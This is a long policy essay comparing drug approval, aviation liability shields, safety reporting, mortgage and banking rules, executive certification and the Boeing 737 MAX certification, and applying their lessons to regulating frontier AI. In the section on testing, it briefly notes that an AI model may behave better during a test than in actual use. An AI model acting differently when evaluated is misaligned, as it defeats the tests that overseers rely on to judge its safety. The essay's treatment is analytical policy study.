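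Michigan gave drug companies the protection from lawsuits that Congress had not. Under a law that took effect in 1996, patients could not sue over a drug that the FDA had approved and that complied with its approval. The law made an exception for companies that had deceived or bribed the agency, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that patients could use the exception only if the federal government had found the fraud. The law blocked suits by Michigan residents over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The legislature repealed the law in 2023.

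Patients in Michigan lost under this shield because they could not bring claims that patients elsewhere could. We don't know whether it made drugs less safe, and no published study appears to have compared drug injuries in Michigan before and after 1996. Such a comparison would probably find little difference, because companies sell the same drugs with the same labels in every state and would not change how carefully they test a drug for a state with about 3% of the country's population.

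When a state makes it easier to win damages from drug manufacturers, doctors there bear a smaller share of the liability, and *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, by Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, found that they prescribe more. Shielding manufacturers from liability could therefore make doctors more careful, because they would be the only people left to sue. Shifting blame this way would have some benefit to patients, but it would also lead doctors to withhold some drugs that patients need. The study did not test a shield based on drug approval.

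Because the device ruling applied to the whole country at once, it might have changed what manufacturers did, but it also left no state without the shield to serve as a comparison.

### Does review grow stricter after each scandal?

Crawford argues in The Roots of Progress that review bodies tend to tighten their rules after every disaster and almost never loosen them, because loosening a rule looks like not caring about safety. One example is institutional review boards, the committees that judge the ethics of research on people. Crawford relies on psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander's review of a book by the physician Simon Whitney. In Whitney's account, the boards worked reasonably well for about 25 years. Then a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and a federal official under pressure from Congress shut down all research there and at about a dozen other centers,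 often for trivial violations.

Universities responded by hiring administrators to ensure that nobody could find fault with them. One board wanted people having a heart attack to read a four-page consent form. Alexander estimates that the boards save a handful of people a year while the delays they cause kill between 10,000 and 100,000, though that range is too wide to be conclusive.

Crawford also repeats Henry Miller's story about reviewing genetically engineered insulin at the FDA. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, but a supervisor who agreed with the evidence refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The story is an unusually clear description of a defensive decision, but the FDA approved the insulin a month later, so the supervisor's fear delayed patients' access very little.

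The history of drug deadlines is evidence against the idea that rules only ever tighten. Patients with AIDS and drug companies made delay politically damaging, and the FDA sped up drug approval. The tightening Crawford describes may require both a scandal and victims of delay who cannot organize, as future beneficiaries of medical research usually cannot.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a reason to keep approval even if it is sometimes too strict. Before companies had to satisfy a regulator, people knew little about how most drugs worked. Once companies needed evidence to sell a drug, they paid to produce it, and a field of expertise grew up around that evidence. AI Now argues that AI companies have little reason to investigate or document their products so thoroughly. Fines do not give them one, because a rich company can budget for them.

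Crawford's argument and AI Now's can both be right, because a regulator could demand good trials and then be too cautious about the results. The 2.5% convention affects only the second step, and a regulator could relax it for pancreatic cancer without giving up the trials. But the two steps are hard to separate completely, because the regulator's power to refuse approval makes companies run the trials. Once a drug is on sale, that power is weaker and less evidence comes in. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

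AI Now worries about the FDA's independence because industry fees pay for much of the agency's review work, and the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. The review deadlines were introduced with the same fees. A regulator that depends on its applicants for money may come to fear their complaints more than the public's.

Crawford would rather rely on liability, and credits it with much of a roughly 90% fall in factory injuries after early 20th-century laws made employers pay for accidents. AI Now notes that drug companies generally remain liable after approval, so a government can use both approval and liability. It would lose liability if it copied the rule for medical devices.

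### Could it work for AI models?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. In 2024, they found the fit weak but thought it might improve. The table applies their conditions to frontier AI as of late 2026.

| Condition | How drugs meet it | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A product the law can define | Each drug is a particular molecule | Mostly unmet |
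| Companies the regulator can identify | A known sponsor files each application | Met for the largest developers, but not for everyone who modifies their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known injuries and large samples of patients | Partly met |
| A regulator that can check the testing | Companies register trials and submit the results | Partly met, mostly with the developers' consent |
| Control over unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and police all help to enforce the rules | Mostly unmet |

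A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model, and customers can connect it to new tools or, if they have a copy, change how it behaves. The regulator then has to decide how much a model must change before it counts as a new product. If the threshold is low, the regulator will have to review thousands of minor changes, but if the threshold is high, it may miss the change that makes a model dangerous.

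The timing of the review is also a problem. An unreleased drug harms nobody, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model. To prevent break-ins during internal testing, like those that prompted the YouGov poll, a regulator would have to start its review before training or testing, well before any decision about release.

The main developers are easier to identify because training the most capable models still takes huge data centers, which few companies can afford and which outsiders can detect. Companies that adapt an existing model are much harder to identify this way because they need far less computing power.

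Testing is the condition Carpenter and Ezell emphasize most. Evaluators can now measure some dangerous abilities quite well, for instance by asking a model to break into a simulated computer network. But unlike a drug trial, such a test may show that a model can do harm without showing how often it will. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. And testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to American financial regulators before 2008, whose stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

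Even good tests are of limited use if the regulator can't check them. In May 2022, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, who had access to hundreds of measurements of each bank every quarter. No AI regulator has anything similar. The White House's review of frontier models is voluntary, and outside testers generally see only what a developer agrees to show them.

Enforcement is even harder. A patient who wants an unapproved drug has to get around doctors, pharmacies and insurers, but anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose developer has published it for download. Developers abroad are also beyond an American regulator's reach. Carpenter and Ezell cite the encouraging precedent of European countries, which used to be laxer about drugs than the United States but moved toward its approach. But AI rules would need more international agreement than drug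 rules did, because a dangerous model in one country could harm people anywhere, whereas a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it.

The AI Now Institute suggests reviewing particular uses of AI, such as a tool that diagnoses one disease. A regulator can say what such a tool is for and test whether it works, so many of the conditions that hold for drugs would also hold for it. But the review would do little about dangers that come from the underlying general-purpose model. For those, AI Now looks to financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread through a whole system.

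Governments may be able to create some of the missing conditions. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government had no general power to block drugs before they were sold, and the FDA developed its methods over decades alongside advances in statistics and cancer research. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter AI rules, such as duties to register models and report accidents, could help regulators learn what they need to know before they begin approving models. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning.

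## Statistical studies of liability shields and certification in aviation and finance

The American liability shield for makers of small aircraft is easier to study than the one for medical devices, because it starts only when a plane turns 18. The shield can therefore cover one plane but not another of the same model built a few years later. Mortgage lending has a similar cutoff, a debt limit below which lenders have more protection in court.

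### Small aircraft

By 1994, Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt, as Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) recounts. People could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever made, including thousands from the 1930s and 1940s that were still flying.

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars most claims against a plane's manufacturer once the plane is more than 18 years old. It covers planes with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying a scheduled service. People who were not aboard can still sue, and so can patients on emergency medical flights. A manufacturer also loses this protection if the injured person proves that it knowingly hid required information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and that the information relates to the harm. The injured person can prove this in court, without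 the federal finding of fraud that Michigan's drug law required.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) starts from the fact that pilots and manufacturers can both prevent crashes. No division of accident losses between them gives both a full reason to be careful. Suppose an inspection costs a pilot 4 and lowers the expected loss from accidents by 10. If the manufacturer would pay 70% of any loss, the inspection saves the pilot only 3, so the pilot skips it. If the pilot bears the whole loss, the inspection saves the pilot 10 and is worth buying, but the manufacturer has no reason to spend 4 on a design change that would also save 10. An even split would persuade each side to spend 4 to prevent a loss of 10, but not to spend 6.

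A liability shield would normally make pilots more careful and manufacturers less careful, and the accident rate would reflect only the combined effect. In this case, the manufacturer had designed the plane at least 18 years earlier. It could still issue recalls, but these usually cover a whole model regardless of each plane's age. Any change in accidents when the shield began should therefore come mostly from owners and pilots.

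Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law, controlling for model, year of manufacture and age. A plane had about a 0.74% chance of an accident in a given year, and losing the right to sue lowered that chance by about 11%. A second test, using only planes that reached 18 after the law had passed, also showed a fall of 11% to 12%. When they analyzed the data as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the fall disappeared, as it should if the law was the cause.

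The estimated fall depends on the assumption about how accident risk normally changes as a plane ages. It is 19% if the risk changes in a straight line and 10–12% if the line can curve. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, which could have been due to chance. The main estimate in the version Helland and Tabarrok published in 2012 was 13.6%.

Helland and Tabarrok also found that owners changed their behavior, retiring old planes sooner and flying them much less at night, when a crash is more likely to kill someone. For other precautions, they had to rely on accident reports, and planes that crash are not typical. They therefore looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, since unforeseen weather can cause careful and careless pilots alike to crash. In these accidents, pilots without the right to sue were more likely to have filed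 a flight plan and worn a seat belt, and their planes were more likely to have had a recent inspection.

It is less certain that the law saved lives. The 2008 version found that only minor accidents fell. These made up 12% of the total, and the estimates implied that nearly all of them had vanished. Helland and Tabarrok thought this fall was too large. The same version suggested that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year, but this figure assumes that deaths fell in line with all accidents. Tabarrok's summary of the published version reports a fall in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure. The estimate for accidents as a whole is more stable than the estimates by severity.

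A shield can also affect safety through the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Some people kept flying old planes, and others turned to homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous. They estimated that the aging fleet made the accident rate 25–35% higher between 1981 and 2000. The estimate depends on how much liability contributed to the fall in sales, but it shows how making producers pay for accidents could increase the number of accidents.

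Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the 1994 law, although their members would lose the right to sue. They evidently thought cheaper new planes were worth more than that right. Passengers lost the same right, and they had less control over the flight.

AI users, like pilots, can control some risks. A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills can cap the payments, have a person approve the large ones and test the agent on old invoices first. If the developer had to pay for every mistaken payment, the company would have less reason to take these precautions. But users can't inspect how a developer trained a model, and the developer of an online model can change it overnight. Pilots also need a license, must fly with an instructor at least every two years, and may die in a crash they cause, while a careless user of an AI agent may harm only strangers. Helland and Tabarrok warn that consumers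 of other products might not respond as pilots did, because flying is heavily regulated and pilots have a great deal of safety information.

The timing of the shield also matters. A manufacturer still faces lawsuits over a new plane for 18 years, which gives it a reason to design the plane well. A shield for new AI models would begin while the developer was still deciding how much to spend on safety, and the aviation study did not measure how producers respond to a shield that starts so early. The closest parallel to an old plane is an old model that people downloaded years ago and that its developer can no longer update, though the developer chose to release it in a form that nobody could withdraw.

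### Forgiveness for reported mistakes

Pilots can avoid some penalties by reporting their own mistakes. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, to that crash.

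Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not fine someone or suspend their certificate for a violation if four conditions hold:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
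- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA removes the names from the reports and returns a stamped slip to the reporter. If the FAA learns about the violation from someone else, it can still investigate and record a violation, but the slip protects the reporter from the penalty. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and its rules bar it from using them for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

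Injured people lose nothing from the waiver, because it removes only a regulator's penalty and they can still sue. The public also benefits, since the pilot must describe a mistake that others may not have noticed. But a pilot who suspects that a controller saw the violation has a good reason to file a report even if it teaches nobody anything, because the report does not have to be useful to qualify for the waiver.

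Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. This rise doesn't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous unless we also know what share of errors pilots report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors one year and report 10% of them. If they make 800 the next year and report 20%, reports rise from 100 to 160 while errors fall by a fifth. If they instead make 1,200 and report 20%, reports rise to 240 while errors rise by a fifth.

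SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that ASRS reports are not a valid statistical sample, though people often treat them as one. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports.

There is better evidence that the reports carry useful information. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts from about 2.3 million reports, roughly one for every 280. It also says the reports considerably influenced a 1981 rule limiting cockpit distractions. But NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

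Someone also has to act on the information. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. According to FlightGlobal, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA failed to analyze the data sufficiently or act on it in time.

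Fear of blame may have kept other warnings out of the system. An NTSB staff member told the board that FAA managers often discouraged reports "because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. A waiver protects the person who made the mistake, but not a manager whose office looks worse with every report.

### Mortgages with legal protection

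After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that a borrower could repay. A lender that failed to do so could be sued, but the law presumed that "qualified" mortgages met this requirement. According to the Center for Responsible Lending's *A Smarter Qualified Mortgage* (2019), the consumer finance regulator set the main limit for these mortgages at 43% of the borrower's monthly income, counting payments on all debts, with some exceptions.

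*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) used the sudden change in lenders' legal risk at this limit to estimate its effect. The affected loans were mostly very large mortgages, because loans that the government-backed buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept were exempt. Interest rates on affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, or $600 to $900 a year on a $600,000 loan. But of every 100 loans that lenders would have made above the limit, about 15 were never made, 17 became smaller relative to income, and 68 went ahead at the higher rate.

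Some lenders seem to have stopped offering these loans rather than charge for the extra legal risk. Few borrowers would have given up a loan over such a small price increase. Refusing to lend was safe, since a family that can't get a mortgage has no claim under a rule about careless lending.

DeFusco and colleagues estimated that the cut in borrowing would have lowered default rates only slightly during the housing crisis. Rice Business' *How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit* explains that the rule was based on a strong link between default and the ratio of debt to income, but the link was weak. The estimate is hypothetical, because no housing crash of that size has happened since the rule took effect. Still, the lost loans are a measured downside, and the benefit looks small.

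Having an independent inspector confirm every borrower's ratio would not have made the condition any better at preventing defaults. A safe harbor for AI developers would have the same weakness if it depended on a test score that did not predict harm. Developers would withdraw or redesign products just outside the limit, which would do little to improve safety.

The regulator came to doubt the ratio it was using. *Ability to repay a mortgage*, by Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, describes the regulator's plan to reconsider it. The regulator later adopted a limit based on the price of the loan instead. A lender charges more when it expects more risk, so the price is some evidence of how risky the lender thinks the loan is. AI regulators have no equivalent measure yet, though insurance premiums could become one.

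### Reports and ratings written for protection

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank that fails to report one can face a large fine, while American law protects it from customers' lawsuits over the reports it files. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modeled what happens when the fines are too high.

Suppose a report costs a bank $50 and the expected fine for missing a laundered payment is $100,000. The bank will report any payment with more than a 0.05% chance of being laundered money. If the fine rises tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.005%. Suppose also that the authorities can investigate only 1,000 reports. If banks report just the 1,000 most suspicious payments and 60 of them are laundered money, investigators can find all 60. If banks send 50,000 reports that include 95 laundered payments, and investigators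 can't tell which are most suspicious, they will find about two.

Banks in the second case report more of the crimes, but they also report tens of thousands of innocent payments, which makes the crimes harder to find. At the extreme, a bank that reports everything helps the authorities no more than one that reports nothing. Takáts argued that American reporting trends fitted the model, although such trends are weaker evidence than a comparison of similar banks facing different fines. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

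The aviation system also risks being flooded with reports, because filing one takes little effort and protects the pilot. But pilots report events that happened to them, while banks are often guessing about someone else's conduct. NASA also employs experienced aviation staff to sort the reports. An AI law that heavily punished missed incidents but not useless reports would push developers to report too much, as banks do, especially if software could write the reports.

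The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put similar pressure on credit rating agencies by making it easier to sue them and giving regulators more power to penalize them. Many investors had blamed these agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds, for giving high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they had become more accurate.

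The agencies instead gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that did not later default. Their downgrades also became less informative, since bond and share prices moved less in response. In the threshold model, the law raised *a*, the agency's blame for approving something bad, and barely changed *b*. An investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may sue, but a sound company that pays more to borrow because of an unfairly low rating will struggle to prove what it lost.

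The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had little business. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang believe that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more reputation to protect there. Their study had no comparison group of raters unaffected by the law, so lingering caution after the crisis could explain part of the change, although they tried to account for the state of the economy.

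An AI auditor is in much the same position as a credit rater. If people can sue the auditor for passing a dangerous model but not for failing a safe one, it has a reason to fill its reports with warnings, which readers would soon learn to ignore. The auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because the client pays its fee. These two biases will not necessarily cancel out, since the same auditor might be vague with everyone and lenient with its largest client.

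### Signatures that name a person

Unlike a liability shield, a compulsory signature can increase a person's exposure to blame. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was willful.

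Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied two ways companies make their profits look better. A company can change its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research to save money this quarter. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the first method became less common and the second more common.

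An executive can truthfully certify accounts that show a foolish cut in research. Certification may therefore have reduced misreporting while encouraging decisions that hurt the company later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a new body to oversee auditors and imposed stricter checks on financial controls, and accounts drew closer scrutiny after Enron, so the whole change can't be attributed to certification. Similarly, an executive at an AI company who had to certify that it ran every planned test could plan fewer tests and still sign truthfully.

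The words "to their knowledge" limit the effect of a signature. Many executives ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own departments. This may uncover problems, but it also gives the executive someone to blame. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Several of the company's former finance chiefs admitted to fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy of all charges in 2005.

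Britain chose a different way to hold individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalize the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have required managers to prove that they had taken such steps. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this requirement, so regulators have to prove that the manager did not take them.

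Managers still have good reason to keep records of what they did, but whether those records reflect real care depends on how closely the regulator reads them. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. The regulator later found that a supplier's letter of assurance was not a reasonable step on its own, and fined the bank's former chief information officer for relying on the supplier's assurances without doing enough to check that the supplier was ready.

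That decision comes closer than the American certificate to rewarding a verified precaution, because the manager had to test the claim as well as pass it on. But a few enforcement cases can't show that banks became safer. In a 2020 review, most firms told the regulator that the regime had improved behavior, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

### What earns the protection

The results differ more by kind of condition than between aviation and finance. Pilots and credit raters both became more cautious when they had more to lose. Pilots could prevent accidents by being more cautious, but raters could only change their opinion of a company run by someone else.

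| Rule | What reduces legal exposure | Who can reduce the harm | What the rule makes people reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-aircraft law | The age of the plane | Owners and pilots | Nothing new, but concealment can end the shield |
| Aviation reporting | A prompt report of one's own mistake | Aviation staff and the FAA | A mistake that others may not know about |
| Qualified mortgages | A debt ratio under the limit | Lenders and borrowers | The borrower's finances |
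| Suspicious-activity reports | Filing a report | Banks and investigators | Customers' transactions, useful or not |
| Credit ratings after 2010 | A lower rating | Mainly the company being rated | Nothing new about the company |
| Executive certification | An honest belief that the accounts are true | Executives and their staff | Known fraud and weak controls |
| Senior Managers Regime | Reasonable steps | The named manager | Who is responsible for what |

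A condition that a company can meet with paperwork, such as the filing that cost 1 in the earlier example, rewards an action that may not reduce the risk. The mortgage limit shows that a condition based on an accurate measurement can be almost as bad. The aviation waiver avoids part of the problem because the pilot's report is useful to others, but the pilot gets the waiver whether or not anyone fixes the hazard.

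The small-aircraft law requires almost nothing of manufacturers, yet accidents fell, because the shield shifted the cost of accidents back to people who could prevent some of them. That result doesn't support a shield when the people who would bear the loss have no control over the risk. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients can't protect themselves by taking more care. The 1994 law made an exception for people on the ground, who are in a similar position, and let them keep their claims.

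### Immunity for faults that a developer discloses and corrects

Several AI proposals borrow from the aviation system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NIST, the American standards agency, run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, alongside compulsory disclosure of the severe ones. A government could go further and waive penalties for faults that a developer discloses and corrects.

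Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes ignores a safety limit that the law requires. The penalty is 500. If the developer does nothing, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out. Fixing the fault costs 20 and lowers the chance that the regulator will learn about the past violation to 4%. Publicity and lawsuits after a disclosure would cost the developer a further *x*.

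| Choice | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 |
| Fix the fault and keep quiet | 40 |
| Fix and disclose it, without immunity | 520 + *x* |
| Fix and disclose it, with immunity | 20 + *x* |

Without immunity, the developer will fix the fault but never disclose it. With immunity, it will disclose the fault if *x* is less than 20. The waiver here increases disclosure more than repairs, and it works only if disclosure does not harm the developer too much in other ways.

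That conflicts with injured people's rights. Keeping their claims intact protects them, but if a disclosure gives them the evidence they need to sue, *x* may be large enough that the developer stays silent. The aviation system handles a similar problem by keeping names confidential and excluding accidents. An AI law could protect the report itself while letting victims prove the same facts from other evidence. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation. Thousands of pilots can make the same mistake, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a detailed report might identify the developer even with the name removed.

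The banks' example suggests other limits. A developer that could earn immunity for any fault it mentioned would have a reason to list every fault it could imagine. The law could require enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the fault, and grant immunity only after that outsider confirmed the correction worked. It could also exclude deliberate or repeated violations, as the FAA does. Some faults in AI models have no reliable correction, so the law would need to accept other precautions, such as withdrawing the feature.

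A liability shield can also protect people who look for faults. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid creating a gap in liability. A researcher who breaks a model's safeguards to test them could then report the result with less fear of a lawsuit, while the developer would remain responsible for the fault. Injured people would lose less under this arrangement than if the developer were immune, as long as it does not excuse an auditor who knowingly passes a dangerous model.

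### Insurance in place of immunity

Insurance leaves the victim's claim in place and helps to pay it. It also gives the developer certainty about its costs, which is much of what the developer would want from a liability shield. But an insured company has less to lose, so it may take less care.

Trout says insurers have a "net regulatory effect" when they prevent more harm than insurance causes by making companies careless. Suppose a company's activities cause expected harm of 20 without insurance, and cover would make it careless enough to raise that to 26. If the insurer's inspections then remove 9, expected harm falls to 17 and the public gains. If they remove only 3, expected harm is 23, which is higher than without insurance. Insurers can make the company pay part of each loss, charge it more when its precautions are poor, monitor it and refuse to renew its cover. They can also pay for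 safety research that no single company would fund.

Trout expects smaller gains for ordinary product accidents, which customers and lawsuits already push companies to prevent, than for catastrophes that hit outsiders. Trout would bar a developer from meeting an insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would mostly be covering its losses with its own money. Developers that jointly owned an insurer would have a reason to watch one another, since they would share the cost of claims.

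Insurers have improved safety before. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices. Deaths then fell sharply, while insurance became easier to get. These are selected successes, and many of the people who contributed to the proposal work for insurers or a company that insures AI. The proposal also describes failures, such as years of confusion over what policies covered after cyberattacks.

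Insurers have not priced much of the AI risk they now carry, because it falls under older policies that do not mention it. Loss records will not be enough to set prices, because the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months and last year's losses come from weaker systems. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues therefore want insurers to test the agents themselves and adjust premiums to the results. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could also produce thousands of claims at once, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to bear.

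Unlike most reviewers, an insurer loses money if it covers a dangerous company too cheaply and loses a customer if it turns away a safe one. It therefore has both an *a* and a *b*, although the lost premium may be far smaller than the public's loss when a good product can't find cover. The insurer also cares only about harm it would have to pay for. If a policy pays at most 300 and an accident could do harm of 1,000, the insurer has as little reason to prevent the other 700 as the company that owned only 300. For the largest risks, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest a joint insurer for frontier developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and government support. Government support would leave taxpayers bearing part of the loss, so the government would need its own way to check that developers had taken precautions.

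## Accident investigations: who signed and who was blamed

Statistical studies can show whether harm rose or fell after a rule changed, but they rarely show what people knew when they approved something. Investigators can often find out, because they can read internal emails and test records and question the people who signed. They did so after two crashes of a new Boeing airliner, the collapse of top-rated mortgage securities in the 2008 financial crisis, and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car.

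### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes.

Boeing employees did much of the certification work. American law lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and approvals to qualified people outside the government, which is called delegated certification. Boeing employees with this authority stayed on the company's payroll but acted for the FAA when deciding whether part of a design met its rules. A special FAA office kept some decisions for itself and supervised the rest.

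Delegation gives a regulator access to more experts than it could hire. After the crashes, the FAA formed a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation does not in itself make planes less safe if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA office may have had too few specialists for the 737 MAX, and it knew too little about one piece of flight-control software to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

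Boeing had added the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the plane's new, larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed turns, then made it more powerful so it would also work at low speed. MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air, although the plane had two. On both flights that crashed, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

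The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs what Boeing and the FAA knew. Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but it cites internal emails and interviews for the main events.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result |
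| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An employee acting for the FAA agreed | The committee found no evidence that this employee told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agreed to the removal without knowing about the redesign |
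| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee acting for the FAA raised concerns about false sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them | The employee did not pass the concerns on |
| August 2016 | Boeing had already announced that experienced 737 pilots would not need simulator training | The FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator |

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the managers who approved the redesign. He told the committee's staff that when he approved it, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long to react. Teal had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

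The officials who agreed to change the manual relied on Boeing in much the same way. JATR found that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date with changes to MCAS. It also found that the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS because the system had been removed from the draft manual. AI developers also change their models during development, so a reviewer who works from early documents could approve a model that differs from the one the company releases.

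The committee's evidence suggests that Boeing was trying to save money more than to avoid blame. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each plane it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option for 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing and the FAA did later use certification as a defense, suggesting that the plane had complied with the rules. JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, replied in effect that complying with every rule does not ensure safety when complex systems interact in ways the rules' writers did not foresee.

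In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees acting for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had reason to keep quiet, because an employee who delays a design can expect trouble from a manager that week, while a crash may never happen. In the threshold model, this gives the employee a high *b*, the share of blame for delay, even though the FAA's name is on the approval.

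The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later. The delay fits Carpenter's account of regulators' reluctance to reverse their own approvals. But the FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding the planes, and it had already sent pilots emergency instructions, so fear of admitting a mistake is only one possible explanation.

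Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. Eight months later, after seeing how MCAS behaved in a simulator, he told a colleague in a message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then hid the change to MCAS from the FAA to protect Boeing's sales. The defense argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that the government wanted a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

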